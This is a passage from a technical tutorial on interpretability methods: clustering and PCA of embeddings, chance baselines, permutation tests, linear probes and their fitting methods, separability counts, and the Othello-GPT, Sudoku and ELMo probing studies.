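The distance measure matters too. *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies average linkage to a robot-control model and notes that no single measure suits all of the model's layers.

Finally, we reorder the rows and columns of the similarity table so that members of a cluster are next to each other, and colour each entry to make a heatmap. If we had listed the toy embeddings as key, ball, key, ball, their heatmap would look like a checkerboard. The order in the table above gives two blocks of high similarity instead. Reordering makes groups easier to see but adds no evidence for them, and it will produce some faint blocks even with random vectors.

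### Finding the main axis of a group

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average from a group of vectors, then finds the direction along which they vary most, called the first component. Each later component is the direction of largest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The toy embeddings have a variance of 9 along the object axis and 1 along the position axis, so the first component is (1, 0), which accounts for 90% of the variance. The keys have a value of 3 along this component and the balls have −3, so it separates them at both positions.

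This works only because we included both objects. If we run PCA on the key cluster alone, subtracting the average removes what the keys have in common, and the first component is position. Clusters that point in opposite directions should therefore go into PCA together. We can find them by clustering on the absolute value of the cosine, which treats −1 and 1 as equally close. All four toy embeddings then form one group, separate from any vectors nearly perpendicular to them.

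Now suppose the agent represents position more strongly than object. We shrink the object axis to 1 and stretch the position axis to 3, so the keys are at (1, 3) and (1, −3) and the balls are at (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). The two keys now have a cosine of −0.8, while a key and a ball at the same position have a cosine of 0.8. The clusters and the first component both follow position, and the first component again accounts for 90% of the variance. But the first coordinate is still positive for every key and negative for every ball, so the line where it equals zero separates the keys from the balls.

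If clustering doesn't find a group, the model may still represent that group as a direction. Clustering and PCA are sensitive to whatever varies most, which may be a property we aren't interested in. A linear probe uses labels, so it can still find a direction that accounts for little of the variance.

PCA can also mix two features, because its components must be perpendicular and feature directions need not be. If two independent features of equal strength have directions 60 degrees apart, the first component lies halfway between them. It accounts for 75% of the variance but represents neither feature on its own. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* suggests that this may be why the second component in one of its groups was hard to interpret.

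### How much similarity to expect by chance

The cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 1/16, or about 0.06, in 256 dimensions. If we rotate the space so that one vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector after that vector is scaled to length 1. The squares of its 256 coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/256, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 1/16.

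A cosine of 0.8 between two random directions in 256 dimensions would be almost 13 standard deviations from zero. In the two dimensions of our example it is unremarkable, since about one in five random pairs has a cosine at least that high. The highest cosine we should expect by chance also rises with the number of pairs compared. One hundred items form 4,950 pairs, and for random vectors in 256 dimensions the expected highest cosine is about 0.23.

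Trained vectors are rarely spread evenly over all their dimensions. If most of their variance lies in 16 of the 256 dimensions, the cosines between unrelated vectors will have a standard deviation closer to 1/4 than to the 1/16 expected from an even spread. So 1/16 is a minimum standard, and a better comparison uses the model's own vectors.

Explained variance also has a chance level. Eight random vectors have only seven principal components after centring, so the first two typically explain about a third of the variance.

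A permutation test checks whether a proposed grouping fits the model's vectors better than other groupings would. We first compute a score, such as the average cosine within groups minus the average cosine between groups. We then shuffle the group labels among the vectors and recompute the score, perhaps 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of labellings, including the original, that score at least as high as the original.

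In the toy example, the average is 0.8 within the object groups and −0.9 between them, so the score is 1.7. The only two other ways to split four vectors into pairs score −0.7 and −1. The real grouping scores highest of the three, so its p-value is 1/3, which is very weak evidence even though the clusters are perfect. With four keys and four balls, there are 35 possible splits, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03. This limit can matter for small agents, which often have few relevant embeddings.

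The shuffle should also preserve any structure we already know about. Suppose most of the keys in our sample are near the agent and most of the balls are far away. An ordinary shuffle could then give a low p-value because of distance alone. If we have a key and a ball for every position, we can avoid this by swapping labels only within each position.

### When the vectors confirm their own groups

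A permutation test is meaningless if the groups came from clustering the same vectors. Clustering puts similar vectors together, so its groups will score higher than shuffled ones even if the vectors are pure noise. The groups have to come from somewhere else, such as the environment's record of which object is where. We could also find the groups in one trained model and test them in another trained from a different random initialization.

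Naming a cluster after looking at its members has a similar problem, because people are good at finding something a set of words has in common. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) clustered a language model's activations for different prompts, and people then labelled the clusters from their most frequent words. The labels may well be accurate, but the same clusters can't be used to test them. The study of robot-control models used an AI model to describe the samples nearest to each cluster's centre, which could miss a mixture of unrelated cases further out.

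*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* avoids this by having a language model label 750 of the metaphors using only their text, not embeddings. The labels showed one dominant image for time and many less common ones, which also contradicts the claim of two clusters.

Another solution is to write down the expected similarities in advance. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on artificial languages. In one language, each input had one of two colours and one of four shapes, and the model had to output the combination, such as "red circle". In one table of predicted similarities, each entry was the number of attributes that two inputs shared. In another, only inputs with the same output were similar. The researchers measured how strongly each table correlated with the real similarities between activations.

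Early in training, the correlation with the shared-attribute table was close to 1 for some models, although nothing in the required outputs linked "red circle" to "red square". As training continued, the attribute groups faded and inputs grouped by output instead. The early groups remained when Zhao and colleagues left out all pairs with the same output, so they did not arise just because inputs with the same output were close together. The attribute groups faded most near the output and could persist in earlier layers. These models saw the same small dataset thousands of times. An agent trained repeatedly on a fixed set of trajectories might behave similarly, so clustering several checkpoints and layers is worthwhile.

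### What clustering has found in language models

Dalvi and colleagues' study of BERT was an early large example. Three annotators examined 279 of the 1,000 clusters from the last layer and judged 243, or 87%, to be meaningful. Some distinctions were surprisingly fine, such as separate but neighboring clusters in the tree for decimal numbers used as percentages and those used for sums of money. But the standard was generous, since a shared prefix was enough to make a cluster "meaningful". When the researchers compared all 1,000 clusters with existing categories, requiring 90% of a cluster's tokens to fit, 30% of the clusters matched a part of speech and 23% matched a pattern of capital letters.

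They also tried to assign new words to these clusters. Choosing the cluster with the nearest average worked poorly because the clusters had irregular shapes. Logistic regression trained on the cluster labels did better, reaching 75% precision on held-out data. Some of these groups were therefore easier to separate with a linear boundary than by distance to their averages.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, offer an explanation for why such groups form. They start from a table that records whether each word (row) ever follows each context (column) in the training text. After subtracting each column's average, they use singular value decomposition to split the table into components, ordered by strength. Each component gives every word a positive or negative value. Their theory predicts that a model's embeddings will follow these components,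 and that the model will learn the strongest ones first.

They tested this on two datasets, each with 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts. Individual components had no clear meaning, but words with the same pattern of signs across the first five to seven components formed recognisable groups, such as past-tense verbs, proper names and months. K-means on the leading components found similar groups. The sign method also found meaningful groups in GPT-2's word embeddings. The evidence is mostly word clouds that readers have to judge by eye. The theory also assumes that embeddings have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, which is rarely true.

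These results don't show that each group has its own direction. In our toy example, the sign of the first coordinate identifies a key, but identifying "key at A" requires the signs of both coordinates. A single direction, (1, 3), still separates the "key at A" embedding from the other three. Its dot product with that embedding is 6, and its dot products with the others are 0, 0 and −6. Larger, more spread-out groups may not have such a direction, so we have to check with a probe.

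*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested more quantitatively whether clusters match human categories. It took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from classic psychology experiments, and ran k-means on their vectors from more than 40 language models, using as many clusters as there were human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the human categories and 1 is perfect agreement, embeddings averaged about 0.45 and activations from each model's best layer averaged about 0.55. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the best layer was chosen after seeing the scores, but every model did better than chance.

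The models captured much less of the structure within each category. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues compared such typicality ratings with the cosine between the embeddings of each item and its category's name. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that predict the next word. So even when the clusters are good, distance or angle within a cluster may not measure how strongly an item has the property.

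They also followed OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, through 57 training checkpoints. Its agreement with the human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 steps, then rose more slowly. Over training, the best layer moved from 29 to 23. Unlike the groups in Zhao and colleagues' artificial languages, these groups did not fade, perhaps because large language models are trained on most of their text only once.

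Yu and colleagues also tested whether clusters mattered to a model's predictions. They removed the component of an activation along its cluster's average vector and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer changed. On news topics, the change was about 0.72 in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that they had trained for the task, and only 0.01 to 0.03 in Llama-2, which they had prompted without training. The large effect in RoBERTa isn't surprising, because its classifier computes the answer directly from the activation they altered. The Llama-2 result suggests that a recognisable cluster can have little influence on the output.

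## Training a linear probe and choosing its labels

A linear probe can find directions that clustering misses. To train one, we freeze the model, run it on many inputs and record an activation h for each. We label each activation by whether its input has the feature, such as "the instruction is a key". We then fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that w · h + b is positive for keys and negative for balls. The probe's direction is w divided by its length.

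Different methods of fitting a probe can give very different directions for the same activations, and a small dataset can make a useless probe look perfect. The choice of labels can also determine the result, as it did for the network trained on Othello games.

### Three ways to fit the weights

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability:

P(key | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

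A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. The fit minimises

−(1/N) Σ log P(correct label) + λ‖w‖²,

where the sum covers all N training examples and λ sets a penalty on long weight vectors. Each example pulls on w in proportion to the probability that the probe gives to the wrong answer, so examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it have the most influence.

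Ridge regression codes key as 1 and ball as −1, then minimises Σ(w · h + b − y)² + λ‖w‖². If we first subtract the averages from the activations and the labels, the solution is

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ Hᵀy,

where each row of H is one activation, y lists the labels and I is the identity matrix. The same formula works for a numerical feature, such as the distance to a goal.

The simplest method subtracts one class average from the other:

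w = μ(key) − μ(ball).

The threshold usually goes halfway between the two averages. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this a mass-mean probe.

With two classes, the ridge solution always points along

(S + (λ/N) I)⁻¹ (μ(key) − μ(ball)),

where S is the covariance of the activations around their own class's average. If λ is very large, the direction is close to the plain difference of means. If λ is zero, the formula is that of linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that gives less weight to directions along which activations vary a lot within each class. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) notes that the difference of means is the special case in which the spread is the same in every direction. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression also arrives at S⁻¹(μ(key) − μ(ball)), given unlimited data and classes with the same covariance.

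### When the directions disagree

Suppose an agent's activations have two coordinates. A key contributes (2, 0) and a ball (−2, 0), while position A contributes (1, 1) and position B (−1, −1). The key is then at (3, 1) for A and (1, −1) for B, and the ball is at (−1, 1) for A and (−3, −1) for B. The object direction is (1, 0), but the position direction is not perpendicular to it. The methods give these answers:

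| Method | Direction of w | Angle from the object direction |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 0° |
| Ridge regression with λ/N = 2 | (3, −1) | 18° |
| Ridge regression with no penalty | (1, −1) | 45° |
| Logistic regression with almost no penalty | (1, −1) | 45° |

All four probes classify every activation correctly. The direction (1, −1) is the best one for reading the object because position cancels out, so the dot product is 2 for both keys and −2 for both balls. It also leaves the widest gap between the classes, so logistic regression on separable data converges to it as the regularization penalty approaches zero. But it is a poor direction for changing the object, because it changes the position as well. Adding (2, −2) to the ball at A gives the key at B, while adding (4, 0) gives the key at A.

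The methods agree if the other features are perpendicular to the object direction, as they were in the toy embeddings we clustered earlier. Superposition makes that unlikely in a real model.

Marks and Tegmark found that editing activations along the difference of means changed the output of LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters much more than editing along a logistic regression direction. They trained both probes on true and false statements about which country a city is in, then used the directions to edit the model's activations for statements about Spanish words. On a scale where 1 means the model treats false statements exactly like true ones, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The gap was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the scores were 0.58 and 0.55.

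Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, compared the directions that different methods produce. They gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions from the developer and the user, and trained probes to predict whose instructions it would follow. At each method's best layer, balanced accuracy was 81% for the difference of means, 92% for logistic regression and 97% for the discriminant formula. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine between the difference-of-means and discriminant directions was only 0.022, close to the 0.016 typical of random vectors in a space of that size. The average was still only 0.296 between the logistic regression and discriminant directions. A description of a feature's direction is therefore incomplete unless it names the method used to find it.

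The difference of means also picks up anything correlated with the label. If three quarters of the keys in the toy example are at A and three quarters of the balls are at B, the difference becomes (5, 1), which partly reflects position. Matched pairs solve this problem. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that subtracting within pairs cancels whatever the two members share, so we should record both a key and a ball at each position where we can.

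### Penalties and class balance

The penalty λ matters most when there are few examples relative to the number of dimensions. Without it, logistic regression on separable data has no finite solution, because lengthening w keeps making the correct labels more probable. The discriminant formula can't be used if there are too few examples to invert S, so people add a small multiple of the identity matrix to S.

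The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the activations. If we double every activation, weights half as large give the same predictions with a quarter of the penalty. Researchers therefore often standardise each coordinate first, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* does this and sets λ to 10. The means and standard deviations should come from the training data only. To get a direction in the original activation space, we have to divide each fitted weight by its coordinate's standard deviation.

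The best value of λ depends on the dataset, so researchers usually choose it by cross-validation. They split the training data into five parts, train the probe on four, and score it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. They do this for each candidate value of λ and keep the one with the best average score.

Class balance affects both the score and the threshold. If 90% of the instructions are keys, a probe that always predicts "key" is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on keys and the accuracy on balls, so the same probe scores 50%. We can also balance the classes by discarding examples from the larger one. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses 5,000 examples of each class and splits each class 80/20 into training and validation data, which keeps both sets balanced.

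Fitting the probe more than once is also worthwhile. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports results from 100 probes, each fitted to a different random subset, usually of 1,600 sentences. If the direction changes a lot from one subset to the next, the data don't determine it, even if every probe is accurate.

### How many labellings a probe can fit

A probe in 256 dimensions has 257 adjustable numbers, including the constant. That is enough to fit many datasets whose labels mean nothing. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many. In the version with a constant, which *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) uses, the number of ways to label N points in n dimensions that a linear probe can separate perfectly is

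2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, n)],

where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a. There are 2^N labellings in total. The formula holds for points in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on a line. If they are not in general position, the number is lower.

If no three points lie on one line, three points in a plane can be given two labels in 8 ways, and a line can separate the labels in every case. Four points can be labelled in 16 ways, of which 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 are separable. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings in which opposite corners have the same label and adjacent corners have different labels.

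*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines the proof, which adds points one at a time. If a boundary that separates the existing points according to some labelling can pass through the new point, tilting it slightly puts the new point on either side, so that labelling yields two new ones. Every other separable labelling yields one. Requiring the boundary to pass through the new point removes one dimension, so the number of labellings that yield two equals the count for the existing points in n − 1 dimensions. In the plane, three points have 8 separable labellings, 6 of which yield two when a fourth point is added, so four points have 8 + 6 = 14.

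Dividing the count of separable labellings by 2^N gives the probability that a random labelling is separable, which equals the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most n heads. In 256 dimensions, every labelling of up to 257 points is separable, because 256 or fewer tosses can't produce more than 256 heads. For 514 points, the probability is exactly one half. It falls sharply around that point, from 99.9% for 450 points to about 0.02% for 600.

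A probe's training accuracy can be inflated even when the dataset is too large for it to separate perfectly. An unpenalised least-squares probe in 256 dimensions gets about 72% of 1,000 random labels right and about 56% of 10,000, but it would get 50% on new data.

Real activations may occupy fewer dimensions than the space has. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) notes that if the points lie in a subspace, its dimension replaces n. For a gridworld agent whose activations span only 40 of its 256 dimensions, the halfway mark would be 82 points instead of 514. This requires the points to lie exactly in the subspace. An unpenalised probe can use even tiny variations outside it by giving them very large weights, which is another reason to use a penalty.

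### Reading a claim that topics are separable

Cover's count helps with a study by Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*. They took abstracts of scientific papers on six topics, such as physics and statistics, and recorded each model's activation at the last token. For each of the 15 pairs of topics, they fitted a support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between classes, with settings that made any error extremely costly. If it made no errors on the pair, they called the topics linearly separable. Most of the 11 models separated nearly every pair in their best layer:

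| Model | Dimensions | Separable pairs out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 2,304 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 3,072 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 3,584 | 14 |
| GPT-J and Mistral (7B) | 4,096 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 4,096 | 15 |
| Mistral Small 3 (24B) | 5,120 | 15 |

The number of dimensions alone cannot explain this separability. Each topic had between 14,560 and 20,000 abstracts, and the smallest pair of topics had 31,324 points. In 5,120 dimensions, a random labelling of 10,242 points has a 50% chance of being linearly separable, and with 31,324 points the chance is effectively zero. Saglam and colleagues were aware that small samples can be separable by chance, and left out economics and quantitative finance, which had fewer than 4,000 abstracts each.

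The comparison between models is less convincing. The number of separable pairs never falls as the dimension rises. Saglam and colleagues suggest that larger spaces capture complex meanings better, but a probe with more weights can also fit more exceptions. Given 40,000 random labels, a least-squares probe would match about 56% of them in 768 dimensions and 65% in 5,120. The smallest GPT-2 already had an average accuracy of 96.7%, so much of the difference between 0 and 15 separable pairs comes from the last few percent of abstracts. A fairer comparison would reduce all the models to the same number of dimensions, or measure accuracy on new abstracts.

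Separability also doesn't show what the probe relies on. Computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable once the researchers masked the rarest 10% of words, while other pairs stayed highly separable until the researchers masked 50–60%. In another test, the models' activations for questions with an instruction to think step by step were separable from those for the same questions without it. This isn't surprising, since only one set of inputs contains that sentence.

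Saglam and colleagues also treat the difference between topic averages as perpendicular to the boundary that separates the topics by the widest margin. In our toy example, the difference between averages is 45 degrees away from that perpendicular, so success with one direction is little evidence of success with the other.

### Splitting by episode and sweeping over layers

To learn whether a probe works on new cases, we have to test it on data it was not trained on. For an agent, this means putting each episode entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, because consecutive activations are often nearly identical and a label such as "the instruction is a key" stays the same throughout an episode.

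If we record 100 episodes of 20 steps each, we have 2,000 activations but only 100 independent labels, and a probe in 256 dimensions can separate 100 tight clusters however we label them. If we put a random 80% of the time steps in the training set, nearly every episode will appear in both the training and test sets. The probe could then score close to 100% on the test set even if we had assigned the instructions by tossing a coin. With the same coin-toss instructions, it would score about 50% if we split by episode.

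Researchers usually train a separate probe at every layer and plot the accuracies. The shape of the curve is informative, but its highest point tends to overstate that layer's accuracy. With 100 test episodes, a probe that guesses at random between two labels has an average accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of 12 such probes would average about 58% if their errors were independent, and somewhat less in practice because neighbouring layers are similar. We should therefore choose the layer, the penalty and the fitting method on validation episodes, then report the accuracy on separate test episodes.

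### Othello and the label that changed the result

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer with 512 dimensions, called Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. Its training data contained only the names of squares, not the board or the rules. After 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They then removed every game with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data. The error rate on games with that opening was 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

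Li and colleagues tested whether the network represented the state of the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were right 77–80% of the time, compared with 71–73% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, small neural networks with one hidden layer, reached 98.3%, compared with about 74% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation of the board appeared to be nonlinear "in an essential way".

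The linear score is close to that of a probe that can detect empty squares but can't distinguish the colours of pieces. About 53% of the squares were empty, so a probe that identified all of those and assigned colours at random to the rest would score 53% + 47%/2, or about 76%.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same trained network and changed the labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, not on their colour. They therefore labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from that player's point of view. On 1,000 games that they had not used for training, the results were:

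| Probe | Accuracy at the earliest point probed | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |
| Linear, on an untrained network | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| Most common state for that square and move number | 61.8% | 61.8% |

The untrained network is a weak comparison, since always answering "empty" would do better than 37%. The last row is a more useful baseline, and the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scores far above it.

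We can see why the label matters by drawing a square whose corners are the four combinations of two facts: whether a disc is mine or yours, and whether black or white is to move. A line can separate "mine" from "yours". But a disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. Those are opposite corners, so no line can separate black from white. A nonlinear probe can combine the two facts, which explains the high score in 2022. If we looked only at positions where black is to move, "black" and "mine" would be the same label, and a linear probe would work for both.

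Both groups also tested whether the network used the board it represented. They edited the activations to change one square, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting wrong and missing moves as errors. Li and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe's output matched the new board, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that can't occur in a real game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues added the linear probe's direction at every layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc.

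Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and got almost the same result. Their linear probes were about 75% accurate for colours, and for "mine" and "yours" their accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of Nanda and colleagues' at every layer. They also found that a probe can predict a label accurately even when the network doesn't use that feature. In the last two layers the probes remained about as accurate, but editing the network's representation of the board there had no effect on the next move. A one-layer network also represented the board linearly without appearing to use it.

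### Sudoku and the search for the right unit

Kniazev and Fijalkow (May 2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, repeated this kind of search on a network they trained on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. In Sudoku, the player fills a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit once. The network has eight layers and 576 dimensions, and it completely solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

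The researchers began with the obvious label, the digit in each cell, and trained 81 probes, one per cell, on the activation just after the last clue. Accuracy levelled off at about 80% in the middle layers. With Othello in mind, they then considered what the network needs to know to choose a move. They trained 729 probes, one for each combination of cell and digit, to predict whether that digit could go in that cell. In layers 4 to 6, these probes correctly identified the full set of possible digits for every cell.

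For a given digit, the probes for two cells had a cosine of about 0.33 if the cells shared only one of row, column or box, about 0.65 if they shared two, and about zero if they shared none. We would expect these values under a simpler description, in which each candidate direction is the sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length, one each for the row, the column and the box. The cosine would then be 1/3 for cells that share one of these and 2/3 for cells that share two.

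Kniazev and Fijalkow tested this by training 243 probes for whether a digit is already present in a given row, column or box. These probes were also perfect from the middle layers onwards and, unlike the candidate probes, stayed perfect in the last layer. A digit can go in an empty cell only if it is absent from the cell's row, column and box. A single threshold on the number of these groups that contain the digit is therefore enough to decide whether it can go there, since the answer is yes for 0 and no for 1, 2 or 3. The same information does not determine which digit is in a filled cell, because a 5 could be present in the row, the column and the box without being in the cell where they meet.

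The number of dimensions isn't a problem here, because Kniazev and Fijalkow trained the probes on 5,120 puzzles and tested them on another 1,280. A linear probe with 577 adjustable numbers can separate half of all labellings of 1,154 points, far fewer than the 5,120 used for training. The cosine similarities between probes are weaker evidence than they look, because cells in the same row also have correlated labels, which could make their probes similar whatever the network does. Their intervention is more persuasive. They edited the activations so that the three group probes would classify the next digit as already placed. Editing layer 4 lowered the logit for that move by about 25, from an average of 16.8, and changed the network's first choice in over 99% of 300 cases. These results all come from one network and one type of puzzle.

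The study also shows that a probe's threshold can fail while its direction still separates positive from negative cases. When the same group probes were applied later in the solution, the share of completely correct answers fell towards zero. By then most digits were present in most groups, so the threshold learned from the nearly empty grid was wrong. But the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, stayed at about 1 in layers 4 to 7. This figure is therefore worth reporting alongside accuracy for an agent whose situation changes during an episode.

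### Is trying labels discovery or overfitting?

In both studies, researchers tried one label, got a mediocre score, and then found another that worked. Luck can't explain scores like these on a large test set, even though trying more labels makes a lucky success more likely. On 1,000 independent test cases, the best of 20 useless yes-or-no labels would score about 53% on average. The second label tried in the Othello study scored over 99%.

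The more serious worry is that some label will always work if we allow any label. A linear probe can perfectly read "the activation's 17th coordinate is positive" from every network, including an untrained one. We learn something from a successful label only if we can state it in terms of the task and a probe can't read it equally well from an untrained network. "Mine" and "yours" meet this standard, as does "this row already contains a 5", but a complicated formula adjusted until the probe succeeded would not.

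Success with a new label does not support the claim tested with the old one. Othello-GPT does not represent black and white as directions across all positions, and the 2022 result is still evidence of that. The 2023 result supports a different claim, about whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is. Because each label tests a separate claim, researchers should report every label they tried, including those that failed.

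Once a label has worked, we should test it on data we didn't use to choose it. Testing it on new episodes from the same model rules out luck. A separately trained model is a harder test, and the labels "mine" and "yours" still worked when Hazineh and colleagues trained their own network. It is better still to use the label to predict something new. Kniazev and Fijalkow's explanation implies that networks trained on other puzzles with explicit constraints should represent the groups that the constraints apply to, rather than individual cells. They leave that test to future work.

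The corridor task has the same structure as Othello. The correct turn depends on whether the instruction is a key or a ball, and on which side the key is. The agent should turn left if the instruction is a key and the key is on the left, or if the instruction is a ball and the key is on the right. These two cases are again opposite corners of a square. If a late layer keeps only the chosen turn, a probe for the instruction will score about 50% there, even though the model represented the instruction a few layers earlier.

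Before training any probes, we might predict that they will decode the instruction from the middle layer and the turn from the last one, each with at least 95% accuracy. We can use one set of episodes to try other labels and layers, then test the final choice once on 400 new episodes. If the true accuracy is 95%, the measured accuracy will have a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a probe that decodes the instruction from one that has partly memorised the training episodes.

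## Checking that a high probe score comes from the model

Suppose a probe correctly identifies the instruction in 95% of new episodes. The score isn't luck, but the agent may still have learned nothing about instructions, for any of four reasons:

- The probe learned the task itself. With enough weights and examples, a probe can work out a label from almost any activations that preserve the input, even those of a random network.
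- The input already gives the answer. If the key is still in view, a probe on the pixels might find it too.
- The probe reads a correlated feature, such as the side of the screen where keys usually appear.
- The test cases resemble the training cases, as they do when both sets contain frames from the same episode.

Two episodes can share a maze layout, so we should hold out whole layouts as well as whole episodes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, took a similar precaution with probes for harmful requests. Safe and unsafe prompts in the dataset share alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos therefore put each type of prompt in the same group as its contrasting type, trained the probes on seven groups and tested them on the eighth.

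### An untrained copy and the raw input

To find out how much of a score comes from training, we can give the model random weights, run it on the same inputs and fit the same kind of probe. The random model can score almost as high as the trained one. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to label English words with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks. A linear probe labeled 96.6% of words correctly on ELMo's second layer, and 96.3% on a copy with random weights above the word embeddings. Random layers scramble the embeddings but usually leave each word identifiable, and most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can do well just by identifying the word.

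The copy of ELMo with untrained later layers kept the trained embeddings, so comparing the model with it tests only what the later layers learned. Randomising the embeddings as well would test the whole model. An untrained copy can also be too weak a comparison, as it was in the Othello study.

A probe on the raw input shows how well we could predict the label without the model. For an agent, how much input to include depends on what we're testing. If we want to know whether it remembers its instruction, we should use only the current frame. The object is no longer in view, so this probe should score about 50%, and a higher score on the activations means the model has carried information forward. A probe on every frame since the start would find the object in the first one, but that wouldn't be evidence that the agent lacks memory. If we want to know whether the model has computed something,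 such as which moves are legal, we should use the whole history.

For language models, the raw input is the text. On the prompts with shared alarming words, Tsatsos's probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in area under the ROC curve. On prompts from other sources, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29–42% of one set of benign prompts that sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting alarming wording.

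### Random labels and selectivity

We can also keep the model and replace each label with the result of a coin toss. A test score well above 50% then shows that information has leaked from the training set into the test set. But this check can't show whether the probe is powerful enough to learn the task on its own, because no probe can predict coin tosses it hasn't seen.

Hewitt and Liang designed random labels that a probe can learn, which they call a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it wherever the word occurred. If "dog" happened to get "preposition", it was a preposition in every sentence. Grammar gives no clue to these tags, so the probe has to memorise one for each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. On ELMo's first layer, the results were:

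| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved the probe's accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points, but it also let the probe learn most of the random tags. The probe's high score is therefore weak evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, did not reliably help.

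The linear probe's selectivity was also higher on ELMo's second layer (31.4) than on ELMo's partly untrained copy (20.6). This suggests that the probe relied less on recognising individual words when it used ELMo's trained activations.

In a control task for an agent, the time step or the maze layout could take the place of the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) similarly uses the position in a sequence. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning lead to the correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning do so more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control gives all the activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. In the layers the paper focuses on, all 50 probes did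 better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 in area under the ROC curve for one model and 0.26 for the other.

Low selectivity can be hard to interpret, because activations contain the word's identity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model for the tag instead of training a separate classifier. The method got 74% of random tags right, which made it look like the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

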